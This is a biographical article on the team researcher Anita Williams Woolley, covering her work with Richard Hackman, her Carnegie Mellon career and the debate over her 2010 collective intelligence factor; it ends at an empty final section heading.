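# The career of Anita Williams Woolley, from Harvard to Carnegie Mellon

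## Training at Harvard and the experiments with Richard Hackman

Anita Williams Woolley is an organizational psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies why some teams solve problems better than others and, more recently, how artificial intelligence changes teamwork. Her main subject is collective intelligence, by which she means a particular group's ability to solve a wide range of problems together (Ferringer, *The Science of Teamwork in the Intelligence Community*, 2024). Two teams with equally clever members can differ in this ability because it belongs to the combination of people.

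Woolley earned all three of her degrees at Harvard University. *Anita Williams Woolley*, her Carnegie Mellon University faculty profile, lists an A.B. in psychology, an A.M. in social psychology and a Ph.D. in organizational behavior. She went to college on a scholarship from the US Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which helps pay for a degree in return for later military service. Porter, writing in Carnegie Mellon's magazine in 2011, describes a wet weekend when her unit had to get through an obstacle course meant to test problem-solving. Members took turns in command, and every attempt failed. Woolley, the only woman in the unit, went last. She asked questions instead of giving orders, sketched in the mud and got the others trading ideas, and the unit made it through on the next try.

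In an interview for Hidden Brain's *The Secret to Great Teams*, Woolley recalled a different exercise, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, that ended badly. The cadet in charge assumed that the few women in the squad would be no use, planned around them and wanted no ideas from anybody. He had misjudged what both the women and the men could do, and when time ran out the squad had left people behind. Both stories are weak evidence about teams, because people tend to remember episodes that fit what they later found. Porter told the first one the year after Woolley's best-known paper appeared, as a kind of prologue to it.

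### What Hackman taught about teams

While in college Woolley also took a course from J. Richard Hackman, the Harvard psychologist who later became her doctoral advisor. She told Hidden Brain she was struck by how much of teamwork depended on how people coordinated their contributions, rather than on what they knew. Hackman had many examples of brilliant people in cockpits and orchestras whose collaboration broke down. He also disputed the idea, common among ROTC cadets, that everything depends on the leader.

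Hackman (1940–2013) taught at Yale and Harvard and was a leading scholar of both job design and teams. With Greg Oldham, he studied what makes a job motivating apart from the pay. *J. Richard Hackman (1940-2013)*, an obituary by his colleagues Wageman and Amabile (2013), credits him with rescuing research on teams from stagnation. In the 1980s, they write, that research dwelt on failures such as poor brainstorming, polarized decisions and groupthink. Groups looked especially bad next to "nominal" groups, in which people work separately and the researcher pools their results. Hackman suspected that this picture was incomplete and went to watch teams that had to get their work right the first time. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *J. Richard Hackman* (2018), a memorial tribute, mentions airline crews, medical teams, intelligence analysts and the Orpheus Chamber Orchestra, which plays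 without a conductor. He chaired 38 doctoral dissertations, and his regular seminar, the "Groups Group", drew faculty and students from universities around Boston. *Hackman to Be Honored at APS Annual Convention* (2013), the Association for Psychological Science's announcement of a tribute symposium, lists Woolley among the presenters.

Hackman's teaching centered on enabling conditions, which are features that someone sets up before a team starts, or early in its work, to make good performance more likely without guaranteeing it. In his last book, *Collaborative Intelligence*, he lists six: a real team rather than one in name only, a compelling purpose, the right people, clear norms of conduct, support from the surrounding organization, and well-timed coaching. He thought it was a mistake to look for a single "active ingredient" of good teamwork, because the conditions work as a set. His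 standard for success was also broader than the usual one. In his view, an effective team turns out a first-rate product, grows stronger as a unit, and helps its members learn.

Nextgov's *4 ingredients of successful teams* (2011) advises leaders to set the goal themselves and leave the team free to decide how to reach it. Hackman also warned that people need time to learn who is good at what, citing the fact that 73 percent of the airline incidents noted by the US National Transportation Safety Board took place on a crew's first day of flying together. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all flights have a first-day crew, because it could reflect how often new crews fly as much as how dangerous they are.

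Hackman summarized his view of leadership in the 60-30-10 rule. In his book, he attributes 60 percent of the variation in team effectiveness to whether the six conditions are in place, 30 percent to the quality of the team's launch, and 10 percent to the leader's hands-on coaching during the work. Woolley still uses the rule, and said she had inherited it from "my advisor" in *Collective Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Your Work Friends released at the start of 2026. She also attributes 60 percent to the conditions, but she attributes 30 percent to how much people keep reinforcing them and 10 percent to encouragement from a leader who makes speeches and keeps everyone motivated.

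The basis for these numbers is less clear. Woolley told the podcast's hosts that Hackman and Ruth Wageman, a fellow researcher on teams, had evaluated the question in teams and found roughly these proportions. In the book, Hackman calls them "my best estimate", which sounds more like an informed judgment than a measurement. Any fixed split is also doubtful, because the share of variation each factor explains depends on which teams one compares. Among teams that all have clear goals and suitable members, those factors cannot explain why one team outperforms another, and coaching would count for more. The categories also overlap, since well-timed coaching is itself one of the six conditions. The rule is probably most useful as advice to leaders to put most of their effort into what happens before the team first meets.

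### The 1998 experiment on when to intervene

The earliest paper in Woolley's *Publications* examines what kind of help benefits a team that is already at work, and when. Researchers and management experts had argued about this for years. One side thought that friction between members held task groups back, and wanted to help them get along. The other side thought the problem was that groups settle early on a way of doing the job and stick with it even after finding out that it is wrong.

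Woolley's *Effects of Intervention Content and Timing on Group Task Performance* (1998) tested the two views against each other. According to Larsen's summary for managers, *The Second Half*, Woolley recruited 30 three-person teams and gave them identical tasks. Some teams received an intervention about interpersonal processes, while others received one about the task, in which they reviewed its requirements, their resources, the obstacles and a strategy for completing it. Some interventions came at the start and others near the midpoint, when groups tend to move from getting acquainted with the work to finishing it.

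The teams that got the task intervention at the midpoint did about twice as well as the others. The discussion worked best in groups that no single person dominated. When Woolley asked members to estimate how productive they had been, those in the weakest groups gave estimates as high as those in the strongest, which is a problem for managers who rely on asking a team how things are going.

Doubling is a large effect to infer from only 30 teams. If Woolley divided them evenly between two kinds of help and two times for giving it, each combination had seven or eight teams, so a couple of unusually good trios could change an average a lot. Still, the reason for the midpoint advantage seems plausible. At the start a team knows too little about its task to discuss strategy usefully, and by the middle it has something to correct.

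The poor results of the interpersonal sessions should be interpreted narrowly. *Teams and Tasks* (2003), an article in *Small Group Research*, points out that such sessions help performance less than task-focused ones in short-term teams on brief, contrived tasks, a combination common in research. Their effects are more positive in ongoing teams, and in short-term teams with real and longer tasks. The article attributes the difference to what members expect to gain. Three strangers who will soon part have little reason to invest in getting along, whereas colleagues who will work together for another year have plenty. The 1998 result is therefore good evidence that a group can benefit from rethinking its approach halfway through, but it gives little reason to think that relationships don't matter.

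Woolley continued to work on the task side of the problem. Her publications include two papers from 2009, one on task focus and one on the difference between focusing on outcomes and on process. She later returned to the theme in advice to intelligence officers, reproduced by Ferringer, saying that people who are supposed to accomplish an objective should not come to see their work as accomplishing a process.

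### The Group Brain project

Hackman was already working with the US government on collaboration among intelligence agencies at the time of the September 11, 2001 attacks. Two days later, Ferringer recounts, he opened a Harvard class by confessing that he had failed the country because his findings had not come soon enough. He then assembled a group of Harvard psychologists and neuroscientists to continue the research. Its official name was the Project on Human Cognition and Collective Performance, but its members called it Group Brain.

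Hackman ran the project with the cognitive neuroscientist Stephen Kosslyn. The National Science Foundation and a technology center at the CIA supported it. Hackman writes in his preface to *Collaborative Intelligence* that Woolley started as a postdoctoral fellow and then, as project manager, "provided superb scientific leadership to us all". The psychologist Christopher Chabris was also one of the researchers. He and Woolley later published together for more than a decade, and he was a co-author of the 2010 paper in *Science* that made her well known.

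The nickname reflected a hypothesis that a group of people could work like a brain, since its members depend on one another as neural modules do. Kosslyn Lab's *Projects* describes the aim as studying how neurocognitive processes and group interaction affect collaboration in analytic teams, whose job is to work out what a body of information means. If psychologists could measure individuals' particular mental abilities, perhaps they could choose team members on that basis. At a 2023 seminar, Woolley described the question as whether assembling the parts and getting them to interact could produce something that functions as well as "a highly functioning brain."

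*Using Brain-Based Measures to Compose Teams* (2007) took up that question with teams that the researchers assembled according to members' abilities. Woolley published it in *Social Neuroscience* with Hackman, Chabris, Kosslyn and two others. In PhotoWings' video interview *Cognitive Scientist Stephen Kosslyn*, Kosslyn describes an experiment of this kind, in which his team paired people with different types of ability and measured how the pairing affected their problem-solving. The 2007 paper's subtitle gives its conclusion, that individual capabilities and collaboration strategies "jointly shape performance". Predicting how a team will do therefore requires knowing how its members work together as well as their test scores.

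The word "jointly" implies a statistical interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. *Bringing in the Experts* (Woolley, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2008) tested for this sort of interaction in analytic teams. Some teams included members with expert-level ability in the mental skills the task required, and some received an intervention that got them to plan their work together. Combining the two factors gives four kinds of team, and the key comparison is whether planning changes how much the experts help.

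Good analysis required both expertise and a shared plan for using it, and expertise without the planning lowered performance. Teams that planned together were more likely to combine their separate pieces of information on the key parts of the problem, and this integration statistically accounted for the combined effect of expertise and planning. The finding fits Hackman's list of six conditions that make success more likely, one of which is having the right people, but in this study that condition did harm when the planning was missing.

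In this experiment, "expert" means someone with high ability in a relevant mental skill, not someone with years in a profession. A veteran analyst may have learned how to get colleagues to listen, or may be attached to a favorite theory, and either could change the result. Ferringer reports that, for a high-performing team, Woolley prefers a person with moderate expertise and good social skills to the world's expert with no social skills. The 2008 experiment varied planning, not social skill, so support for that advice has to come from other work.

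It is unclear how this result fits with the one from 1998. In the earlier experiment, teams benefited from discussing strategy at the midpoint, and those that discussed it at the start did only about half as well. In the later experiment, planning clearly helped, even though it presumably took place before most of the work. One possible explanation is that the two discussions served different purposes. Members who differ in measured ability need to decide at the outset who should do what, and they can do so before they know much about the problem.

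### From assembled teams to working ones

Around 2006, by Hackman's account, he and his colleagues had an awkward meeting with Fred Ambrose, the CIA officer who had backed much of the research. They had found intriguing parallels between brains and groups, but had not found a way to turn them into the advice he wanted on how to design and lead intelligence teams. Kosslyn suggested that Hackman write a short book on the implications, which he could easily finish within a year. The book, *Collaborative Intelligence*, took about four years.

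The book's first chapter begins with Project Looking Glass, a simulation Ambrose devised in which a "red team" of scientists and engineers spent several days planning a terrorist attack while a "blue team" of intelligence and law enforcement officers tried to work out the plan. Woolley and Hackman both took part in the research on it. The red teams regularly won. They began by reviewing their purpose and what each member knew, and they worked through their breaks. Members of the blue teams introduced themselves by agency and job title, then were unsure what to do next. As they grew frustrated they asked for more data, and two blue teams together sent more than 150 requests for information. Meanwhile they neglected their own members' expertise. One observer noted that a member with extensive knowledge of a relevant subject had withdrawn and that nobody was asking for his input. A teammate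 said "Honey, let us handle this" to a computer scientist who tried to explain the terrorists' likely cyber tactics.

This looks very much like the 2008 result among professionals, with able people, no shared plan for using their abilities, and poor analysis. But Looking Glass can't establish that the missing plan was the cause, because the red teams differed from the blue teams in many other ways. They had the easier role, since an attacker picks one target while a defender has to consider them all. They had also spent a day together immersed in the outlook of the people they were playing, and they shared an identity as scientists, whereas the blue teams brought their agencies' rivalries with them. Any of these differences could have produced the gap. Woolley attributed part of it to the difference between offense and defense, and later wrote a paper on that subject.

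In the 2008 experiment, the researchers assembled the teams and decided which would have experts and which would plan, so a difference between the four kinds of team was unlikely to come from rivalry between agencies or from good managers who happened to attract good people. This design strongly supports the conclusion that planning changed how much expertise helped, at least on that task.

Laboratory experiments leave out much of what Hackman thought important. A team that exists only for an experiment has no organization around it, so researchers can't use it to study the value of organizational support. They can score what the team produces, but Hackman's other two tests of an effective team, whether it grows stronger as a unit and whether its members develop, take longer than a laboratory session. The members have no reputations to protect and, as critics of the 1998 experiment might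 say, no reason to care whether they get along. Hackman's Harvard colleagues wrote that he still loved the laboratory "in a wistful sort of way", but knew that its answers would be no more than good enough for his purposes.

How well the results apply depends a good deal on the team. A surgical unit that has worked together for years has had time to learn who knows what, so it might gain little from a planning session. A new interagency task force is much more like the teams in the experiments. Its members are often strangers who don't yet know one another's expertise, and they have a problem to solve before they have had time to learn it.

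## The move to Carnegie Mellon, posts and honors

In 2008 Woolley left Harvard for Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where she became an assistant professor of organizational behavior and theory at the Tepper School of Business. She had worked on the Group Brain project since finishing her doctorate in 2003. She has stayed at Carnegie Mellon since the move.

Two sources agree on the years Woolley joined Carnegie Mellon and became an associate professor, but not on the months. A profile on Coursalytics, an executive education website, gives January 1, 2008 and January 1, 2015. ScholarLink's *Dr. Anita Woolley*, a directory entry for prospective graduate students, gives July of the same years. July fits the academic calendar better, and the January dates may be defaults that a database fills in when it has only a year. ScholarLink also dates her tenure, meaning a permanent post, to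 July 2017, which Coursalytics omits. Both sources give June 30, 2022 as the end of her time as an associate professor, and Coursalytics lists her as a full professor from the next day.

On that day she also became the school's associate dean of research. She had just spent three years chairing the university's Institutional Review Board, which decides whether research on human subjects is ethical enough to go ahead. Her term as associate dean ran from 2022 to 2024, according to ET Edge, a conference organizer that hosted her as a speaker in 2025. ScholarLink lists the end date as July 1, 2024. The exact day is less certain than the year because only ScholarLink gives it, and neither source is a university announcement.

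The university's pages are consistent with this. Carnegie Mellon University's undated page *Param Vir Singh* lists Singh, a professor of business technologies and marketing, as associate dean for research. McNally's *Tepper School Announces Academic Leadership Updates and Welcomes New Faculty* covers the leadership changes for the 2025–26 academic year without mentioning that post, as one would expect if the change had happened earlier. The Tepper School of Business's 2026 faculty list also has Singh in the post, and it lists Woolley as Professor of Organizational Behavior and Theory, with no administrative post.

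Many profiles give an outdated rank for Woolley. One from Carnegie Mellon University lists her as an associate professor, and GESDA's *Anita Woolley* (2025) has "Assistant Professor" in its heading but "Professor" in its first sentence.

### Teams on offense and defense

Much of Woolley's early work at Carnegie Mellon grew out of her dissertation, which distinguished outcome-focused teams from process-focused ones. Outcome-focused teams change their methods when those stop serving the goal, while process-focused teams may keep theirs even after the goal has shifted. Woolley developed a survey and an observational measure of this difference using laboratory teams, then studied teams of MBA students and American Red Cross staff. In both settings, the outcome-focused teams adapted better to change and did better on open-ended, creative tasks.

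In *Playing Offense vs. Defense* (2011), published in *Organization Science*, Woolley argued that a team's position in a contest strongly affects whether it focuses on outcomes or process. She studied teams in the US intelligence community. Those on offense came to focus on outcomes and concentrated on finding out what their own members knew and could do. Those on defense came to focus on process, setting up procedures to search their surroundings thoroughly but overlooking what their teammates already knew.

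This closely resembles what happened to the blue teams in Project Looking Glass. Since Woolley worked on both, the two accounts probably describe some of the same teams and shouldn't count as separate evidence. The field study also has the same weakness as the simulation, since the people on each side may have differed in ways unrelated to their role.

Woolley and three co-authors addressed that problem in 2013 with two laboratory studies that randomly assigned teams to offense or defense. The same differences appeared, and random assignment makes it unlikely that they came from the kind of person on each side. But it can't separate the effect of a defensive outlook from the effect of the defender's harder job. This may not matter much to a manager, since real defenders have both. Defenders would do well to ask what their own people know before they request more data.

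The 2013 studies also included teams whose situation changed partway through. These teams switched from offense to defense more easily than from defense to offense, so a group that has been fending off a threat may stay defensive after the threat has passed.

### People who belong to several teams

Members of a laboratory team give one project their full attention, but most workers divide theirs among more than one team. In 2007 Mark Mortensen, Woolley and Michael O'Leary used a survey of more than 400 managers to estimate that between 65 and 80 percent of workers belonged to more than one team at a time. The estimate is rough because it relies on managers' impressions.

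The three researchers turned this into a theory in *Multiple Team Membership* (2011), published in *Academy of Management Review*. They also drew on interviews and observations at a contract research and development firm. They mainly argue that the number and variety of teams a person belongs to have different effects. Belonging to many similar teams can raise productivity but hinders learning, while belonging to a wider variety of teams helps people and teams learn but somewhat reduces productivity.

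An engineer who works on five nearly identical bridge inspections, for instance, can reuse the same checklist and has good reason to work quickly. She learns little that is new and has little time to think about it. If the five projects are a bridge, a tunnel, a dam, a budget review and a hiring committee, she meets people who know different things, but after every switch she needs some time to remember where she was. A company that puts its staff on more teams to increase both output and learning may therefore have to choose between them.

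This theoretical paper proposed these relationships without testing them. It makes claims that other researchers can check, and many have drawn on it. The *Journal of Applied Psychology* published a special issue on the subject in 2019, and Woolley tested part of the theory in a 2018 study with her student Pranav Gupta.

The theory also complicates Hackman's advice to leaders, because the right people for a team have often been picked by several other leaders too. Each leader can get the conditions right for their own team and still end up with exhausted members, because nobody is looking at all the teams together.

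### The lab, its funders and its students

Woolley directs the Collective Intelligence Lab (CI-Lab) at Carnegie Mellon. Its sponsors have included the university, the National Science Foundation, the US Army Research Office and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. According to ET Edge, the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Research Lab and corporate partners have also sponsored the lab, and its current sponsors are DARPA and the National Science Foundation. In 2019 DARPA awarded Woolley's team $3 million for research on AI that could coach people and teams. She led the project with two Carnegie Mellon colleagues, the decision scientist Cleotilde Gonzalez and the roboticist Henny Admoni.

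Military agencies are interested in small groups that have to combine scattered information under pressure, and their funding has shaped which questions Woolley could study in depth. The Army Research Institute, for example, supported the 2013 experiments on offense and defense.

Several people who trained in the lab became regular co-authors. An old Carnegie Mellon membership list includes Gupta, Ben Ostrowski, Ki-Won Haan and Ping-Ya Chao as students, along with five former students and postdocs who had taken posts elsewhere. One of these five, Ishani Aggarwal, went to the Brazilian School of Public and Business Administration and shares eight entries with Woolley in *Publications*. Much of their joint work concerns cognitive style, a person's habitual way of taking in and processing information. They found that the mix of styles in a team affects how much it focuses on process.

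Jin Wook Chang, later at Korea University, worked on the 2013 experiments. Young Ji Kim went to the University of California, Santa Barbara. Ella Glikson went to Bar-Ilan University in Israel and continued to write with Woolley. Their joint work includes a 2020 review of research on how much people trust AI.

Anna Mayo wrote with Woolley about teamwork in health care and about how groups use, or fail to use, their members' expertise. In 2020 the Interdisciplinary Network for Group Research, a scholarly society to which Woolley belongs, gave Mayo's dissertation a prize named after Hackman. Mayo took a post at Johns Hopkins University and later returned to Carnegie Mellon's college of public policy. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Steering Committee*, she now directs CoLab, which brings together the university's researchers on collaboration, and Woolley, her former teacher, sits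 on its steering committee.

### Networks of caregivers

Woolley also belongs to AI-CARING, a research institute that develops AI to help people over months and years. Georgia Tech leads it, and the National Science Foundation lists it among 11 new AI institutes that were each to receive about $20 million over five years. AI-CARING's *Research Projects* describes three parts of its foundational work: systems that adapt to a particular user as that user changes, coordination among several people and AI systems, and AI that people have reason to trust. About a dozen Carnegie Mellon faculty take part. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Contributing to Innovations in Caregiving, Agriculture* lists Woolley as the team's member from the business school, alongside specialists in robotics, design and ethics.

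According to AI-CARING's *Anita Woolley*, her part concerns asynchronous collaboration among caregivers in different places, who work on the same thing at different times. A typical case would be an older man who lives at home with help from a daughter in another city, a neighbor, and a weekday aide. If his doctor changes a prescription on Friday and tells only the daughter, the neighbor who looks in on Saturday may give him the old dose.

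These people hardly count as a team by Hackman's standards. Nobody selected them for their skills, some may never have met, and they may not agree on who is in charge. They are therefore a useful test for a field that has relied on studying small groups of strangers who work together for an hour or two, but it is risky to assume that what helped those groups will also help them.

*Transactive Memory in Caregiver Networks Using Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan, proposes AI tools that would give a care network a transactive memory system, which is a shared arrangement for who remembers what and whom to ask. In the example above, such a tool might record that the daughter keeps track of prescriptions and prompt the neighbor to check with her. The plan proposes studying the idea on an online experimental platform. It gives reason to think the approach is worth trying, but no evidence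 yet that it works.

According to a Carnegie Mellon University article on the caregiving project, generative AI is sometimes an unreliable source, and people may rely on it so heavily that they stop talking to one another. Both risks seem worse in caregiving than in an office. A wrong answer about medication can do serious harm, and if a tool replaces phone calls, a daughter may not hear that her father sounds confused. Woolley and her team are nonetheless optimistic that AI can help people collaborate at a distance.

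### Editorial work and honors

Woolley is a Senior Editor at *Organization Science* and a Founding Associate Editor of *Collective Intelligence*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). She joined the board of *Small Group Research* in 2008, the editorial review board of *Organization Science* in 2009, and the board of *Academy of Management Discoveries* in 2015.

The ACM also runs a conference on collective intelligence. ACM's *CI2024 Book of Abstracts* (2024) lists Woolley on the steering committee with Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University and Thomas Malone of MIT, who chairs it. Both have written with her on the subject, and she is affiliated with Malone's research center at MIT. The founders of a young field normally run its journals and meetings, but this makes findings from researchers outside the group especially valuable for judging the field's main claims.

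Coursalytics lists 14 honors for Woolley, seven from her student years and seven from 2006 to 2011, around the time of her move to Carnegie Mellon. The later seven include two named faculty chairs that Carnegie Mellon gave her early in her time there, the Faculty Giving Chair in 2009 and the Xerox Junior Faculty Chair in 2010.

| Year | Honor | Awarding body | Paper honored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Best Research Proposal, "Cognition in the Rough" workshop | Academy of Management, Managerial and Organizational Cognition Division | Unknown |
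| 2007 | Certificate of Distinction in Teaching | Bok Center, Harvard University | None (a teaching award) |
| 2008 | Finalist, Best Paper of the Year | *Small Group Research* | Probably *Bringing in the Experts* |
| 2010 | Roman Weil Prize for the Best Unpublished Paper on Problem-Solving | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2011 | Best Paper Award | Academy of Management, Managerial and Organizational Cognition Division | Possibly an early version of the 2013 offense and defense study |

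The 2008 entry is most likely *Bringing in the Experts*, the experiment on expertise and planning, because it is the only article in that journal on her publication list. The 2011 entry is much less certain. It may be a paper on offense and defense by the same four authors as the 2013 study, which appeared in the Academy's *Best Paper Proceedings* that year, but those proceedings include many papers that win no divisional prize.

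Neither Coursalytics nor her Carnegie Mellon University profile lists an honor later than 2011, most likely because the pages have not been kept up to date. The university's profile still lists her as an associate professor, a rank she left in 2022.

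## The 2010 collective intelligence study and the dispute over it

Woolley's experiments at Harvard showed what helped a team at one kind of work, such as intelligence analysis, but not whether a team that does one job well will also do well at a very different one. She studied this question with Christopher Chabris, who had worked with her on the Group Brain project, and Thomas Malone, a management professor at MIT who directs its Center for Collective Intelligence. Alex Pentland of the MIT Media Lab and Nada Hashmi, then a doctoral student at MIT, joined them.

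Every author except Woolley listed the center as an affiliation when they published. MIT News reported in 2010 that Pentland's laboratory designed the wearable badges that recorded who spoke and when, and that the National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office and Cisco Systems funded the research. The center later developed an online version of the tests. Its project page, *Measuring Collective Intelligence*, lists 11 further publications, most by Woolley and Malone with colleagues.

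### Carrying the method over from individuals to groups

The study's method came from research on individual intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists summarize this pattern with factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. They call the first factor general intelligence, or *g*. In a varied set of mental tests, it usually accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores, and later factors account for much less.

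Most researchers on teams doubted that groups had a general intelligence like *g* in individuals. They thought a group's ability depended on the situation, so that a team good at writing intelligence reports might be poor at drafting a strategy (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, *g versus c*, 2021). Woolley and four co-authors tested this view in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, published in *Science* in 2010. They looked for a single factor, *c*, that would predict a group's performance across different tasks, as *g* does for individuals.

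The researchers chose tasks that call for different kinds of cooperation. Groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles from an intelligence test, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip with one shared car, and typed a difficult text into a shared document. The researchers scored every group on every task, checked whether the scores rose and fell together, and extracted the first factor, which they used to give each group a *c* score. Each group then did a more complex task that the researchers had not used to compute *c*, to test whether *c* predicted performance on it.

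In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation and the second for 18 percent. For the final task, each group played checkers against a computer. A group's *c* score correlated 0.52 with how well it played, while its members' average intelligence correlated 0.18, too weakly to rule out chance.

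The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, bringing the total to 699 participants. The first factor accounted for 44 percent of the variation, and a one-factor model still fit best when some of the groups did ten tasks instead of five. This time the final task was to design a house, garage and pool under strict building rules. Intelligence predicted the results of 63 people who did the task alone, with a correlation of 0.33. For groups, *c* predicted the results, but the members' average intelligence did not reliably do so.

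The 43 percent figure depends on the number of tasks. With five unrelated tasks, the first factor would still account for 20 percent. If every pair of the five tasks correlates at 0.28, its share is (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or about 42 percent, and with ten such tasks it would be 35 percent. So the 43 percent is mostly another way of stating the average correlation, which is modest. When the researchers counted only the variation that tasks share, the first factor accounted for 31 percent in the first study and 35 percent in the second.

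The checkers and building results are better evidence that *c* is useful, since there would be no reason to expect a score that merely summarized five tasks to predict performance on a sixth. Even here, the result was weaker in the larger second study, where the correlation between *c* and the final task was 0.28 by Rowe and colleagues' tabulation, about half that in the first.

### Social perceptiveness, turn-taking and the share of women

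Woolley and her colleagues then asked why some groups scored higher on *c* than others. Three features of the groups predicted their scores, but group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not. Combining the two studies also showed a small relationship between *c* and individual intelligence.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* | Share of variation in *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 | 17% |
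| Average social perceptiveness | 0.26 | 7% |
| Share of women | 0.23 | 5% |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 | 4% |
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 | 2% |

Social perceptiveness is skill at inferring what others think or feel from subtle cues. In the 2010 paper, the researchers called it social sensitivity and measured it with a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes. In the version that Tomprou, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Speaking out of turn*, people look at 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of several mental states, such as guilt, each expresses.

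The table doesn't support the conclusion many people drew from the paper, that social skill matters to a group and intelligence doesn't. With fewer than 200 groups, the gap between the correlations for social skill (0.26) and intelligence (0.15) could easily be chance. The turn-taking correlation is the largest, but it comes only from the groups that wore Pentland's badges, and the direction of causation is uncertain. One person's dominance may make a group perform worse, but a struggling group may also fall back on its one confident member.

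The result about women drew the most attention, including a 2015 article in *The Atlantic* headlined "The Secret to Smart Groups Isn't Smart People – It's Women". The researchers made a narrower claim. Women in the sample scored higher than men on the eyes test, and this difference seemed to explain most of the link between the share of women and *c*. When the researchers analyzed social perceptiveness, speaking turns and the share of women together, only social perceptiveness remained statistically significant. Malone told MIT News that socially skilled members of either sex help a group.

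The statistical support for that explanation was thin in 2010. The test of whether social perceptiveness carried the effect gave a *p* value of 0.03, meaning a 3 percent chance of a result at least that strong if there were no such effect. But the reported score of 1.93 corresponds to 0.03 only on a one-sided test, which ignores effects in the opposite direction. The usual two-sided test gives 0.054, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. Malone also said the team had not designed the study to look at gender and noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so it needed to be confirmed in new groups.

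### Is there one factor at all?

The most basic objection is that *c* may not exist. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalyzed six samples previously used as evidence for it and found that the general factor explained little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks.

In a one-factor model of the results of Woolley's first study, *c* accounts for about 53 percent of the variation in how well groups solved the visual puzzles and 48 percent in typing, but only 13 percent in moral reasoning and 10 percent in brainstorming. A factor that explains so little of the variation in some tasks doesn't seem very general. A company choosing a team to come up with product ideas would learn little from this *c* score.

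Credé and Howardson also argued that two features of the data may have inflated even these modest correlations. First, some groups may have been too bored or hurried to try. Such groups would do badly on the puzzles, the typing and the shopping trip alike, so a few of them can make the tasks look related. Second, the data are nested, meaning that each group's score comes from individuals who already differ in ability. A group with three able members may do well at everything without having any special ability as a group.

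Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the critics had misinterpreted the correlations with particular tasks, and that the data did not support the claim that effort or members' abilities produced the pattern. They agreed that researchers needed better measures of collective intelligence and a clearer idea of its limits and causes.

Woolley and her coauthors have a reasonable defense of the factor's size, and Rowe and colleagues' meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, helps support it. Across eight samples, *c* accounted for an average of about 30 percent of the variation in each task, well below the 50 percent that some statisticians recommend. But when Rowe gave 85 people an established test of individual intelligence, *g* also accounted for only 30 percent. A 50 percent cutoff would therefore rule out many accepted measures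 of *g* too.

The question about effort is harder to settle, partly because the answer depends on what *c* is used for. A manager who wants to know which team will deliver good work has good reason to count a careless team's poor record against it, but few people would call carelessness a lack of intelligence. In the 2010 study, motivation did not predict *c*. This is some evidence against effort as the explanation, though people who are not trying may not admit it.

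### Is *c* just the members' own intelligence?

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (not Woolley's student Pranav Gupta) raised a different challenge in 2017. In three studies, with 312 people in 106 groups in Britain and India, they found a strong first factor. In one study it accounted for about 50 percent of the variation, more than in either of Woolley's studies. But they concluded that the factor mostly reflected members' individual intelligence. Individual IQ explained around 80 percent of the differences in group IQ, compared with the 2 percent implied by the 2010 correlation.

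If the critics are right, a company can get a smart group simply by hiring smart people. They also have a plausible explanation for why Woolley and her colleagues missed this. A short or unreliable test makes individual intelligence look less closely linked to other things than it is, and the first 2010 study used only half of a standard 36-item test.

However, much of the gap between 80 and 2 percent probably comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta relied heavily on exercises that resemble IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters and solving visual puzzles. Rowe and colleagues found that the correlations among those exercises were some of the strongest in their review. Typing together or planning a shopping trip depends more on coordination. A factor extracted from IQ-like exercises is bound to look more like IQ, and neither set of tasks clearly represents what teams do at work.

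Woolley and her colleagues have not denied that individual ability matters, but they argue that it explains too little of *c* to replace it. In Rowe and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average correlation between *c* and members' IQ was 0.10 in studies by Woolley and her associates and 0.32 in independent studies. Even 0.32 is much lower than one would expect if *c* and IQ were the same thing, but these averages are based on only five samples.

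### Groups that work online

Information systems researchers Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis tested whether *c* would appear when people could not see one another. They describe the experiment in *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017). They first gave four tasks to 91 people working alone and found a single factor that correlated 0.32 with a standard intelligence test. They then gave the same tasks to 324 people in 86 groups that communicated through Gmail's chat.

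This time Barlow and Dennis found no single factor. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, so a group's success at one task did not predict its success at another. They tried every combination of three or more tasks and got the same result. They concluded that the 2010 factor reflected an ability to work well face to face, and they warned managers not to assume that an online group that had succeeded at one task would do well at a new kind of task.

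Woolley and her colleagues had already published evidence against that interpretation. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014) compared 32 groups that could talk in person with 36 that could only type to one another. The first factor accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the in-person groups and 41 percent in the typing groups. Social perceptiveness, measured with a test based on photographs of eyes, predicted *c* equally well in both. That is surprising for such a test, and suggests that it measures a broader skill at working out what other people mean.

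Typing instead of talking therefore can't by itself explain why Barlow and Dennis did not find *c*. A better explanation may be their tasks, which resembled nothing on an ordinary intelligence test. Groups had to think of ways to attract tourists, choose which students a college should admit, and run an imaginary candy company. A later comparison of 21 experiments supports this explanation, since groups showed a single factor on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones. If that result holds up, *c* would apply to a narrower range of tasks than Woolley and her colleagues intended, and would not cover the ill-structured work that makes up much of what organizations need from teams.

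### Pooling the evidence

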